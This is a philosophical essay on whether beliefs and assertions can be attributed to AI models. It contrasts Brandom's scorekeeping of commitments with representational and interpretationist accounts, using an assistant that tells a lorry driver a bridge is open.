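# Attributing beliefs and content to AI systems: social practice or internal representation

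## The question, and the terms it needs

To attribute a belief to an AI system is to say that the system takes something to be the case. People do this all the time, as when they say that a chatbot "thinks" the museum shuts at five or "believes" in a court ruling that never existed. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true, and about what would make them true. On social-normative accounts, the answer depends on the practice of making claims and answering for them, while on representational accounts it depends on whether the system has an internal state that represents a fact and can misrepresent it. The disagreement matters in practice because people act on what these systems tell them, and whether a false answer was a mistake or a deception depends on what, if anything, the system believed.

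Suppose a lorry driver planning a night run asks an AI assistant about a bridge on her route. The assistant's input includes a notice from the traffic authority, and it answers, "The bridge is open to lorries tonight." Is that true? Does the assistant believe it? And what makes its words, or some state inside it, about that bridge? The driver can settle the first question by going to look at the bridge, but that won't help her answer the other two.

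### Propositions, beliefs and claims

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition (the example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief*, 2006). The content of a sentence or an internal state is the condition under which it is true or correct. For the assistant's sentence, the condition concerns one bridge, one class of vehicle and one night. Philosophers disagree about what propositions are made of. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, mentions structures built out of concepts and, as an alternative, sets of possible worlds (roughly, all the ways things could be that would make the sentence true). The choice matters little here, though the possible-worlds version makes it easier to attribute content to something that doesn't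 look like a sentence, such as a map or a pattern of activity in a network.

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) briefly defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. Most philosophers class it as a propositional attitude, a stance that someone takes towards a proposition. People can take different stances towards the same proposition. For example, a driver might hope that a bridge is open while her dispatcher doubts it. So finding a content inside a system is not enough to show that the system believes it. Chalmers points out that a system in which the right concepts are active might be representing a proposition or its negation. Even if we know which one it represents, he adds, the system might hold it as a model of the world, have it as a goal, or merely suppose it for the sake of an "if … then" inference. An assistant might suppose that the bridge is open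 only to work out how long the trip would take if it were.

Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which are subjective probabilities between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks there is a 25% chance of rain. An assistant might have a credence of 0.7 that the bridge is open and still produce the sentence the driver read, which expresses no uncertainty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as the act of claiming that something is the case. Gottlob Frege and C. S. Peirce, both working on logic in the late nineteenth century, insisted on separating the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker does with that content. Someone who says "If the bridge is open to lorries tonight, you will save an hour" repeats the assistant's sentence word for word without claiming that the bridge is open. The assistant's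 answer does have the form of a claim, so it gives the driver a stated belief, meaning a proposition that the system puts forward as true, whether or not it has a matching belief.

Most of the dispute depends on a further distinction, between what the content of an expression is and what makes it have that content. Chalmers labels these semantics and metasemantics. For example, "+" means addition, and a metasemantic theory might explain this by how a community uses the sign. Two people can agree that the assistant's sentence means that the bridge is open to lorries, but disagree about why it means that. One might point to the habits of English speakers, the other to a causal chain running from the bridge through the notice to the machine.

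### Truthfulness and honesty

In everyday talk "truthful" and "honest" are near-synonyms. For AI systems it pays to pull them apart, as Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, do. Truthfulness is agreement between what a system says and the facts. Honesty is agreement between what it says and what it believes. They add a third property, being undeluded, for agreement between belief and fact. In their strictest form, with $S$ ranging over statements:

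$$\text{Truthful: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$
$$\text{Honest: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$
$$\text{Undeluded: } \forall S\,(\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

A system that is both honest and undeluded must therefore be truthful. Run backwards, this means that behind any false statement there is either a false belief or a failure to believe what was said. (A system that has no beliefs and never says anything passes all three tests, which is why nobody should aim for these properties alone.) The driver could be in any of four situations:

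| | The bridge is open (statement true) | The bridge is closed (statement false) |
|---|---|---|
| **The system believes that it is open** | Truthful and honest | An honest mistake, perhaps from an out-of-date notice |
| **The system does not believe that it is open** | True by luck | In a person who believed it closed, a lie |

The bottom row covers two different cases. A system can fail to believe that the bridge is open because it believes the bridge is closed, or because it has no beliefs about the bridge at all. The formula for honesty treats these cases alike, so a machine without beliefs that gave only correct traffic information would count as truthful but not honest. A sceptic about machine belief would probably say instead that honesty doesn't apply to such a machine.

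Evans and colleagues want standards for AI to target truthfulness first, partly because it can be checked against the world without a prior view of what the system believes, which checking honesty requires. Another reason is that training could push a system into believing an advantageous falsehood, and the system would then pass the honesty check. They take no firm position on how to ascribe beliefs, but they expect a good procedure to pick out beliefs that predict what the system does when it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. A good part of the philosophical argument is about whether the first condition is enough without the second.

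### What a language model is

The assistant in the example runs on a large language model, a kind of artificial neural network. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes the network as layers of nodes joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A node adds up its inputs according to their weights, applies a simple function, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers that the nodes produce in response to a given input are called activations. Training gradually adjusts the weights, over an enormous body of text, so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The network learns to assign each candidate token a probability based on all the tokens before it, $P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$. After "To be or not to", a trained model gives "be" a high probability.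 It writes longer passages by adding one token, feeding the lengthened text back in, and predicting again.

The model's context is the text it takes as input, which in the example includes the traffic notice, the driver's question, and whatever the assistant has already written of its reply. Each token starts out as a generic list of numbers, and the network revises that list layer by layer using the other tokens, so that "it" in the driver's question can come to carry information about the bridge. The weights don't change during this process. They may hold a lot of information about bridges in general, and even about this one, but the developers fixed them before anyone wrote tonight's notice. So if anything in the system stands for the state of the bridge tonight, it should be in the activations that the notice produces. Chalmers makes a similar distinction between dispositional attitudes,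 which a person keeps even when asleep and a network would store in its weights, and occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment and would show up in a network's activations.

A model with only this training continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, and then on human rankings of its responses, which favour answers that seem helpful, honest and harmless. The rankings record what people preferred, which only partly overlaps with what is true. The objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does, so we cannot infer from its training that it "just predicts tokens" and therefore cannot believe anything. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It also ignores the later training. They are right, and I think most readers will agree,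 but this only refutes a bad argument against machine belief and gives no argument for it.

### Three accounts of belief

On the social-normative account, developed mainly by the American philosopher Robert Brandom, to have a belief with a certain content is to have a standing, such as being committed to a claim, within a practice whose members hold one another to account. Assertion is the clearest case. In *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, Shapiro (2018) explains the general idea that to assert something is to commit oneself to its being the case, and that the norms of a social practice determine what that commitment involves. Shapiro distinguishes accounts that go back to Peirce, on which the speaker takes on a liability, from accounts like Brandom's, which rely on norms for argument and challenge, and finds the latter easier to defend. If a human dispatcher told the driver that the bridge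 was open, and she then reported a barrier across the road, the dispatcher would owe her reasons or a retraction. Brandom calls keeping track of such obligations scorekeeping. The obvious worry is whether an AI system can have obligations to anyone.

The representational account makes a belief an internal state that stands for a state of affairs, can misrepresent it, and guides behaviour. Its best-known defenders are Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan. Fodor thought of the state as a sentence in an inner language of thought, available for inference and planning. For Dretske, an organism represents that something is so when it has a part whose function is to enter a certain state only if that thing is so, and that part is now in that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with marine bacteria whose internal magnets steer them towards deeper water, away from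 the oxygen that poisons them. Dretske did not think the bacteria had beliefs, which he thought required many such systems, joined together, acquired partly by learning and poised to guide what the organism does. In the bridge example, the account requires an internal state whose function is to vary with whether the bridge is open, and which affects the answer. If the notice is out of date, the state still exists but misrepresents the bridge.

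Interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed in different ways, holds that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict and make sense of its behaviour. Suppose the assistant also plots a route over the bridge, estimates an arrival time for that route, and advises against the detour. The belief that the bridge is open makes sense of all three actions, and for an interpretationist, no separate item inside the machine needs to correspond to that belief. Interpretationism shares the outward focus of Brandom's view, but an interpreter can predict a system's behaviour without holding the system to any commitments.

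None of these definitions includes consciousness, and even people can believe something without having it in mind. Millière and Buckner discuss consciousness in language models as a further topic, after attitudes such as belief. Since "belief" ordinarily names a mental state, and it is controversial whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers proposes to speak of generalized propositional attitudes. These are broad enough that even a thermostat may have them: it represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70. Declan Smithies, by contrast, holds that to believe is to feel conviction or to be disposed to feel it. On that view, a system that cannot feel believes nothing, whatever its commitments or internal states. If Smithies is right, the three accounts can still be applied to the assistant, but what they pick out would need a name other than "belief".

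### The common origin in Sellars

The social-normative and representational accounts both grew out of the work of the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989). Sellars held that the meaning of an expression lies in its role in a practice governed by rules, above all rules about what follows from what. To think that there is a red cube on the table, one must be able to operate within what he called the logical space of reasons, where claims need justification and can justify other claims. He also held that thought and language, in following those rules, build up a kind of map of the world, and that this mapping, which he called picturing, is natural and causal. O’Shea (2012), in *Prospects for a Stereoscopic Vision of our Thinking Nature*, reconstructs how Sellars meant the rules and the picturing to fit together. A community trains its members to say "red" in front of red things.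 Its rules thereby create and maintain a correlation between the word and the colour, which a scientist could study without mentioning rules. Sellars also allowed for maps without language, such as those that bees have through natural selection.

Brandom developed Sellars's ideas about rules, and Millikan developed his ideas about maps. In *The Pragmatics of Making it Explicit* (2005), Millikan compares their positions and says that she takes Sellars's picturing more seriously, while Brandom stays closer to him in deriving the norms of language from social practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* notes that his followers tend to fall into "left-wing" and "right-wing" camps; Brandom usually counts as left-wing and Millikan as right-wing. Millikan also needs a standard of correctness, since a state that cannot be wrong represents nothing, but she derives it from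 biological function rather than social practice. A heart can fail to do what hearts are for, and a representation can fail in a comparable way.

O'Shea thinks that Sellars's combination was coherent and that each heir has weak grounds for rejecting the other's half of it. If so, nobody has to choose one account for every case. An assistant's words could get their meaning from the practice of English speakers while a state inside the machine, with its own content, tracked the traffic notice. But we would still need a reason to prefer one account when the two give different answers about what the assistant believes. For example, the practice might commit the assistant to the bridge being open while its internal state represents the bridge as closed.

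## Keeping score of what an AI system has committed itself to

Claiming that the practice commits the assistant to one thing while its internal state represents another requires first working out what the practice commits it to. Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) offers a method for this. Brandom treats conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which every participant keeps a running score on every other. He took the idea of a score from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis pointed out that the parties to a conversation take certain things for granted at each stage, and that what they say changes these assumptions more or less according to rules.

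In Brandom's account, people keep score of a speaker's commitments and entitlements. A speaker who makes a claim is committed to it and to what follows from it, and others can hold the speaker to both. A speaker is entitled to a claim if they have the right to make it, and they must give reasons for it if others challenge that right. Philosophers dispute whether an AI system can take part in this practice, but the method is easier to understand if we assume for now that it can.

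### How the score changes

MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, describes the simplest version. The scorekeeper has a list of claims for each player and stars the ones that player is entitled to. She uses three relations among claims to update the list. For example, let p be "the bridge is open to lorries tonight", q "a 20-tonne lorry can cross at 22:00", and r "the bridge is closed for repairs". Everyone involved knows that the bridge has no weight limit that would stop a 20-tonne lorry.

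- An inference is commitment-preserving if commitment to the premises counts as commitment to the conclusion. The step from p to q is of this kind.
- An inference is entitlement-preserving if entitlement to the premises counts as entitlement to the conclusion, unless something else defeats it. "Lorries have been crossing all evening" supports p in this way. A speaker could accept it and still deny p, because a repair crew may have shut the bridge five minutes ago.
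- Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other, as with p and r.

When the assistant claims that p, the scorekeeper writes p on the assistant's page and adds q and anything else she thinks follows from it. She checks whether the page already contains something incompatible with these claims. If it doesn't, she stars them without asking for reasons, because speakers are entitled to their claims by default. An appropriate challenge removes the star. The speaker can regain entitlement by making a further claim that supports the first, or by deferring to someone else who is entitled to it. A speaker who does neither is still committed to the claim but not entitled to it, and the other players may impose a sanction, such as no longer taking that speaker's word.

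One way to keep the books is to list only the claims that the speaker has made and not withdrawn. If $A$ is that list, the speaker's commitments are

$$C = \mathrm{Cn}(A)$$

where $\mathrm{Cn}(A)$ contains everything in $A$ plus whatever the scorekeeper takes to follow from it by commitment-preserving inference. A new claim adds an item to $A$, a retraction deletes one, and the scorekeeper works out $C$ again. This matters in a long chat. If the assistant retracts p but has separately told the driver that a 20-tonne lorry can cross at 22:00, it is still committed to q. If it retracts p but stands by "every bridge on your route is open to lorries tonight", it is still committed to p.

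The scoring is less clear when the assistant has claimed both p and r, which are incompatible. MacFarlane's scorekeeper would treat the assistant as entitled to neither. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, objects that Brandom can't intend this, since he allows that someone with two incompatible commitments may be entitled to one of them. Laurier proposes instead that p rules out entitlement to r only if the speaker is entitled to p. Suppose an assistant writes "open" at the top of a long reply and "closed" at the bottom. The driver is safer with MacFarlane's version, at least until she has an independent reason to trust one of the two claims.

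The rules are definite enough to run on a computer. *John MacFarlane's GoGAR* presents a small program that tracks how claims, challenges and retractions change the scores that several agents keep on one another. The program simplifies the game considerably, for instance by assuming that every agent hears every other, so that entitlement passes by testimony to all of them. Piwek has proposed a formal version of the game in the style of proof theory, the branch of logic that studies rules of derivation.

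### Two scores for the same conversation

Suppose the notice in the assistant's input is from yesterday, and this afternoon the traffic authority replaced it with one that closes the bridge for repairs. The driver has not seen the new notice, but an officer at the authority has, and he is reading the conversation as it happens. The driver challenges the claim, and the assistant replies. The officer then sends the assistant the new notice, and the assistant withdraws what it said.

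| Move | The driver's page on the assistant | The officer's page on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: "The bridge is open to lorries tonight." | Committed to p and q; entitled to both by default | Committed to p and q; entitled to both by default |
| Challenge from the driver: "How do you know?" | Committed to p and q; entitled to neither until it answers | Committed to p and q; entitled to neither until it answers |
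| Reply: "The traffic authority's notice lists it as open." | Committed to p and q; entitled to both again | Committed to p and q; still entitled to neither |
| Retraction: "I take that back. The bridge is closed for repairs." | No longer committed to p or q; committed to r, and entitled to it by default | No longer committed to p or q; committed to r, and entitled to it by default |

The two pages agree after the first move even though the officer thinks p is false, because a star does not mean that the claim is true. On MacFarlane's statement of the rules, the officer looks for clashes among the assistant's own commitments, and r is not yet one of them. He can regard the assistant as entitled to a false claim, much as he might a human dispatcher who had read the same old notice. For Brandom, taking someone's claim to be true means undertaking the commitment oneself, which the officer doesn't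 do.

The driver and the officer score the assistant's reply differently. The assistant defers to the traffic authority, and the driver accepts this. The officer knows that the authority has withdrawn the notice, so he thinks there is no longer any entitlement to pass on. Both have applied the same rules to the same words. Brandom's model has no official scorer whose record overrides the others, so any account of what the assistant is entitled to say must specify whose score it relies on.

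In the retraction, "I take that back" removes p and q, which leaves the assistant with no position on the bridge. The second sentence commits it to r. Chatbots often apologise for "any confusion" without withdrawing a claim or making a new one, and a scorekeeper should then still count p as a commitment.

Schaefer (2016), in *Brandom's Account of Reasoning*, finds a gap in the rules for getting entitlement back. We conclude that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, drop the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin, and return to it on learning that Tweety has a jetpack. Schaefer argues that Brandom's account does not allow for the last step, though people reason like this all the time. If being a penguin is incompatible with flying, then anyone committed to "Tweety is a penguin" is not entitled to "Tweety can fly". Learning about the jetpack doesn't change this, and there is no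 reason to withdraw "Tweety is a penguin", since it is still true. The assistant could be in the same position if it said that repair work was under way on the bridge and then that the crew was only painting the handrail. A sensible scorekeeper would restore its entitlement to p, but she would be using her own judgement and not the rule for incompatibility.

### From a place in the game to a content

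The scorekeeper described so far already understands p, q and r. Brandom's larger aim is to use the same materials to explain what it is for a claim to have content. In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning* he says that commitments to claims differ in what counts as evidence for them, what else they commit us to, and what they rule out. These connections make up a claim's inferential role, and for Brandom that role is its content. For example, lorries crossing all evening is evidence for p, and p commits us to q and rules out r. Someone who said "open to lorries" but never accepted that a lorry could cross, and saw no conflict with a closure, would not mean what drivers mean by those words.

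Most of the inferences in question depend on the content of words rather than on logical form. *Robert Brandom on Semantics and the Objectivity of Conceptual Norms* (Wu, 2022) gives the example of concluding from "Jane is taller than Jones" that Jones is shorter than Jane, which is a good inference because of the content of "taller" and "shorter". Brandom calls such inferences material and thinks they give words their content. Responding reliably to the world is not enough. A trained parrot can say "It is red" whenever something red appears, and iron rusts reliably in the wet, but neither can tell what follows from what. A language model at least produces sentences about what follows, so the comparison with the parrot doesn't settle whether the model's words have content.

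MacFarlane makes two points that limit how much the scorekeeping method can show about content. First, the three relations are rules for keeping score, not for drawing conclusions. If p commits the assistant to q, the right response may be to conclude that q, or it may be to give up p, say because a 20-tonne lorry has just been turned back at the barrier. Second, someone who thinks p gets its content from the condition under which it is true can also connect content with practice, by treating truth as a standard for correct assertion. Davidson, for example, explained meaning through truth and still held that facts about meaning depend on how people speak and act. I think MacFarlane is right about this, which means the driver can use Brandom's method without accepting his theory of content.

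Brandom also has to explain where the rules come from, and he answers that the participants institute them by treating some moves as correct and others as incorrect. To begin with, to attribute a commitment is to be ready to impose sanctions on the speaker. These attitudes create the statuses, roughly as a community can make something an offence by treating it as one. Wu points out that Brandom must then avoid implying that whatever a community takes to be correct is correct, a difficulty that concerns people as much as machines. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* counts the first chapter of *Making It Explicit*, which deals with the origin of norms, among the least satisfactory parts of the book.

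### What the method needs, and where it goes wrong

To fill in the table, the driver and the officer needed a transcript and some knowledge of bridges, lorries and the traffic authority, but not access to the model's weights or activations. The same method therefore works for a commercial assistant whose developer keeps its workings secret, and for a human dispatcher. The scorekeeper must know the subject because her own view of what follows from what determines which commitments she adds. If the driver didn't know that 22:00 was within the bridge's opening hours, she couldn't infer q from p.

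This reliance on the scorekeeper has an odd effect, which MacFarlane illustrates with "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", two names for Venus. If a speaker is entitled to "Phosphorus is bright", a scorekeeper who knows that both names refer to the same thing will also credit the speaker with entitlement to "Hesperus is bright", even if the speaker thinks the names refer to different things. Suppose that local people call the bridge "the Narrows" and the maps call it "Harbour Road Bridge". The officer will take a claim made under one name to cover the other, but the assistant may not have connected the two and may give a different answer when asked about "the Narrows". It helps to record the commitments the assistant has accepted separately from those the scorekeeper has added.

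The subject of a chatbot conversation can also change without warning. The driver asks about one bridge, and ten messages later the assistant is describing a bridge of the same name in the next county. Or midnight passes, and "tonight" refers to a different night. A scorekeeper who records the sentences verbatim will find contradictions where there are none, or miss real ones. To avoid this, she has to write out each claim in full, with the place, date and class of vehicle, and ask the assistant what it means when she can't tell.

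A commitment lasts until the speaker withdraws it, but a chat often ends sooner. If the driver opens a new conversation at nine o'clock, the text of the old one may not be part of the model's input. The assistant may then say that the bridge is closed without acknowledging any change of position. A human dispatcher who did this would owe the driver an explanation. The scorekeeper has to decide whether to carry over the commitments from the old conversation. If she does, the assistant has contradicted itself. If she doesn't, any commitment it makes can lapse as soon as a user closes the chat. She can't use the three relations to decide, because applying them requires already knowing whose commitments she is recording.

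The most serious weakness concerns the reasons an assistant gives for its claims. When the driver asks how it knows that the bridge is open, the assistant might answer that engineers strengthened it in 2019. That is no reason to think that it is open tonight, and a scorekeeper who knows the subject will not restore the star, though one who doesn't may accept the answer. But even a well-informed scorekeeper can't deal with a good reason that had nothing to do with the answer, because, as MacFarlane shows, Brandom's score takes no account of what a speaker based a claim on. In MacFarlane's example, Tom says that an apple is ripe and, when challenged, adds that it is a red Winesap. That vindicates him even if he didn't infer that the apple was ripe from its being a red Winesap and doesn't think that the colour supports his claim. Similarly, an assistant that guessed and then found a respectable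 justification gets the same score as one that used the evidence from the start. This may not matter much for deciding whether to rely on p tonight, but it matters more for predicting how the assistant will do on the next bridge, where there may be no justification to find.

### Whether commitment and entitlement are norms

Laurier argues that commitment and entitlement can't correspond to obligation and permission, as Brandom says they do. If someone is obliged to do a thing, they are permitted to do it, but a speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it, as the assistant is on the officer's page after its reply. We also can't define being committed to do something as not being entitled not to do it. Suppose someone has committed herself both to crossing the bridge and to not crossing it. By this definition, the first commitment means she isn't entitled not to cross,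 and the second means she isn't entitled to cross. She could then never be entitled to either, but Brandom says she can be.

MacFarlane finds commitment to a claim puzzling because an obligation is always an obligation to do something or to be in some condition. He knows what it is to be obliged to pay taxes, but not what it would be to be "obliged to" the claim that frogs are amphibians. An account of the assistant's commitment to p therefore has to say what the commitment obliges it to do. It can't be obliged to assert p and everything that follows from p, since infinitely many things follow. It might be obliged to show, when challenged, that it is entitled to its commitment to p, but this explanation is circular because it already uses the notion of commitment to p.

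The available reply is that these statuses were never obligations. MacFarlane draws this reply from Brandom's own comparison with baseball, where a strike is not something a player must or may do. We understand strikes by knowing what counts as one, how they change the score, and what happens after three. MacFarlane imagines scorekeepers who would be playing Brandom's game without ever using the word "commitment". They simply write sentences in a red column or a yellow one, and may sanction a player who has a sentence in the red column that isn't also in the yellow.

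This seems a good enough answer for someone who only wants to check an assistant's claims against one another. Brandom wants more, because he hopes to explain content in terms of what people do. He could try to define the red column through sanctions. Taking the assistant to be committed to p would then mean thinking oneself entitled to sanction it unless it is entitled to that commitment. But this definition still relies on the notion of entitlement to a claim, and MacFarlane leaves open whether anyone can explain that notion without circularity.

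Laurier would start instead from acknowledgements, the acts by which a speaker endorses a claim, and from which acknowledgements rationally require which others. His reason is that on Brandom's scoring rules, anyone committed to the sky's being red is also committed to its not being blue, so having the first commitment without the second is impossible rather than irrational. It would be irrational, though, to accept openly that the sky is red and refuse to accept that it isn't blue. Starting from acknowledgements suits the assistant in one way, since the driver can ask it whether a 20-tonne lorry can cross at 22:00 and see whether it agrees. But Laurier counts acknowledgements as intentional acts, which he says we could not then explain through commitments and entitlements. The driver would need some other reason to think that the assistant's "yes" was such an act and not just a string of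 words.

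## Checking whether an AI system can be held to what it says

The assistant's "yes" can count as endorsing a claim only if the assistant can make claims. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for this. A speaker must produce outputs that have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. They include sanctions because they regard assertion as a social practice with norms. The driver can't check either requirement by rereading the transcript.

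### What could count as a sanction

Butlin and Viebahn argue that a model trained only to predict text fails the requirement about description. Suppose someone gives such a model the first half of a hoax about a closed bridge. Continuing the hoax would be a good prediction, so the model's sentences don't have the function of describing the bridge accurately, even if they happen to do so. Further training can give them that function. Developers have tuned models for "groundedness" (roughly, having a source that backs up the claim) and for "correctness", and Butlin and Viebahn accept that these models' outputs may have a descriptive function. But they deny that anyone can sanction the models.

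In a passage quoted in Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Butlin and Viebahn break sanctioning down into three parts: hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Their examples are a Google model and a DeepMind chatbot. People could mark these systems down for false claims and pass the marks on to them, but Butlin and Viebahn say this would not be bad for them, because the systems have no interests of their own.

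After the assistant has sent the driver to a closed bridge, she and others could respond in several ways:

| Response | What it changes |
|---|---|
| The driver corrects the assistant in the chat | Its later replies in that chat, because the correction is now part of its input |
| The driver stops using it | Nothing in the system, though the company loses a customer |
| The developer retrains it on the error | Its weights, and so its replies to everyone |
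| The company withdraws it | There are no more replies |

All four resemble things that happen to unreliable dispatchers. A correction in the chat shows some sensitivity to a loss of credibility, but the effect may not outlast the chat. Retraining lasts longer, but it alters the system, so it resembles a repair at least as much as a punishment. Withdrawal would be the harshest for a person who wanted to keep the job, but if Butlin and Viebahn are right about interests, the assistant loses nothing when it is withdrawn.

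Other accounts require less. Schlangen (2025) argued in a keynote talk that something is a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences, but the consequences he lists range from mild annoyance to loss of status and loss of freedom. The assistant can annoy the driver by breaking a commitment. Someone who follows Brandom in stressing challenges over liability could ask whether the assistant answers challenges properly, without considering its welfare.

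It's also unclear why the loss has to be bad for the speaker. If a stranger at a station tells you the wrong platform and you never see her again, she loses nothing by it, but she has still made an assertion. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that they only require her to be *capable* of being sanctioned, and that other people on other days could make her suffer for what she says. This deals with the stranger, but it implies that a system could start to make assertions on the day it acquired interests, even if its answers about bridges stayed exactly the same. They might accept that, but the driver has no way to find out whether the system has acquired interests.

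Some philosophers suspect that the question is verbal. Freiman and Miller compare two announcements over an airport loudspeaker, one by an employee and one by a computer. Both have the same function and passengers learn from them in the same way, so Freiman and Miller ask why only one should be called an assertion. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, quotes this argument and thinks that it misses how people normally pass on knowledge. A cooperative speaker considers the hearer's goal in deciding what to say and acts accordingly, an attitude Almotahari calls discursive respect. In a joint activity, anyone who benefits from this respect without returning it is free riding, so if the assistant had discursive respect for the driver, she would owe it respect as well. Almotahari maintains that we owe present-day models no such respect, and concludes that they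 don't have the attitude and can't make assertions. They might be more like reliable clocks, which we can learn the time from although they don't assert anything.

This argument infers what the machine can do from what we owe it. Anyone who suspects that the assistant does weigh the driver's goals can reverse the argument and conclude that we do owe the assistant something. Like the argument from interests, this one makes assertion depend on the machine's moral standing, which is at least as hard to establish as whether the machine can assert.

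### Whether the company makes the claim

If nobody can sanction the assistant, perhaps the driver can sanction the company that runs it, which has money and a reputation to lose. Löhr quotes several philosophers with this view. Philip Nickel finds it absurd to hold a computer system accountable for an assertion, and says that ultimate responsibility lies with persons or companies, or with nobody. Green and Michel say that such systems produce proxy speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, report that most critics similarly think a human being must always be responsible for what machines in general do.

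The proxy view works well if an organisation has endorsed a particular content. If the traffic authority used the assistant to read out its notices, then the authority would be telling the driver that the bridge is open. But a general-purpose assistant says many things that nobody at the company has considered. It might also tell one driver that the bridge is open and another, on the same night, that it is closed. If a scorekeeper attributed all these claims to the company, the company would soon be contradicting itself on most subjects. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, makes the related objection that a proxy speaks for someone in particular, while in ordinary chats usually no identifiable person or body is responsible for the content.

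Löhr accepts the proxy view for purchases. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. He rejects it for conversation, and his main example is an imaginary Alexa 2.0, whose manual warns that it will take about a year to adapt to its owner. The owner tells it to turn the oven on at exactly six and comes home to cold food. Amazon would have to answer for a defective device, but the technicians find no defect. The machine is still learning, and mistakes are part of how it learns. Amazon also has no access to the reasons for this particular mistake. Yet the owner seems entitled to an explanation from someone, since speakers are answerable to their listeners for the truth of what they say. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. He thinks we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots, which he prefers, or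 conclude that chatbots don't speak and that we have no words for what they do.

The example relies heavily on a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. The weights of the assistant in the bridge example stay fixed while it talks to the driver, so its maker can't use continued learning as an excuse. A company can also be responsible for statements it didn't foresee, as a haulage firm is for what its dispatchers tell drivers. Löhr could reply that this is only legal liability, and that the driver wants an answer from whoever told her about the bridge. She may want that, but it doesn't follow that the assistant owes her an answer. Löhr is right that people describe chatbots as promising and apologising, for lack of other words, but people also say that a car refuses to start, so the wording alone doesn't show that chatbots promise or apologise.

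### Being treated as committed and being committed

Löhr's point about vocabulary concerns how people treat chatbots, and in Brandom's theory such treatment creates commitments. Many people ask chatbots for reasons and complain about false answers, so the assistant may already have commitments.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) starts from the same theory but reaches the opposite conclusion. Fenoglio argues that undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice of mutual assessment, where others can challenge and sanction you and you bear the consequences if they withdraw your entitlement. In conversations with chatbots, people do all the assessing and bear all the consequences. On this view, a more capable model wouldn't change this, and no evidence about a model's behaviour could show that it occupied the position, just as playing well doesn't show that someone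 has registered for a tournament. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

This explains well why skill alone isn't enough. The claim that assessment goes in only one direction is less convincing. The assistant can ask the driver how heavy her lorry is, notice that her answer conflicts with an earlier one, and decline to plan the route until she has resolved the conflict. Fenoglio would say that these are effects of a causal process which people interpret as assessment. But if people confer standing, it's hard to see what prevents them from conferring it on a machine that does all this, except that nothing is at stake for the machine.

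The social-normative account of belief requires the assistant to *be* committed to what it says. If being treated as committed were enough, a child could give a doll beliefs by scolding it. The scorekeeping procedure only requires treating the assistant as committed. Someone who just wants to know whether its claims fit together can do this, as she might with a guidebook, without taking a view on whether it really is committed.

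### Following a rule and conforming to one

Even if people agreed to count the assistant as a participant, Sambrotta would still object that language models conform to the rules of the game without following them. A lorry that runs out of fuel just before a red light conforms to the traffic rules in this sense. The distinction comes from Wittgenstein, and Brandom uses it against what he calls regularism, the attempt to explain rule-following entirely through regularities of behaviour. A regularity alone doesn't determine whether a deviation is a mistake or a change in the pattern. Following a rule can't always mean consulting a stated one either, since the speaker would need another rule to interpret it, and so on without end. For inferentialists like Sambrotta, following a rule means taking part in a practice where people treat what one does as correct or incorrect.

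Sambrotta thinks the training of language models leaves them outside the practice of holding speakers to what they say. Adults who correct a child treat the child as having made a commitment and being answerable for it. A model learns which words tend to follow which, and fine-tuning with human feedback adjusts these patterns without making the model responsive to norms as norms.

The contrast between a child's learning and a model's is weaker than it looks. A child's learning can be accurately described as a change in the connections between neurons, but that doesn't show that the child follows no rules. Describing a model's learning as statistical doesn't show that the model follows none either, and "it just predicts tokens" fails as an argument against machine belief for much the same reason. The remaining difference is in the attitudes of the people who do the correcting. Raters rank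 a model's answers but don't ask the model to answer for them. This difference may matter, but if it does, a model could become a rule-follower because its raters changed their attitude, even if their rankings and the resulting weights stayed the same. A follower of Brandom might accept this result, but it fits Sambrotta's view less well, since Sambrotta also requires the system itself to be responsive to norms.

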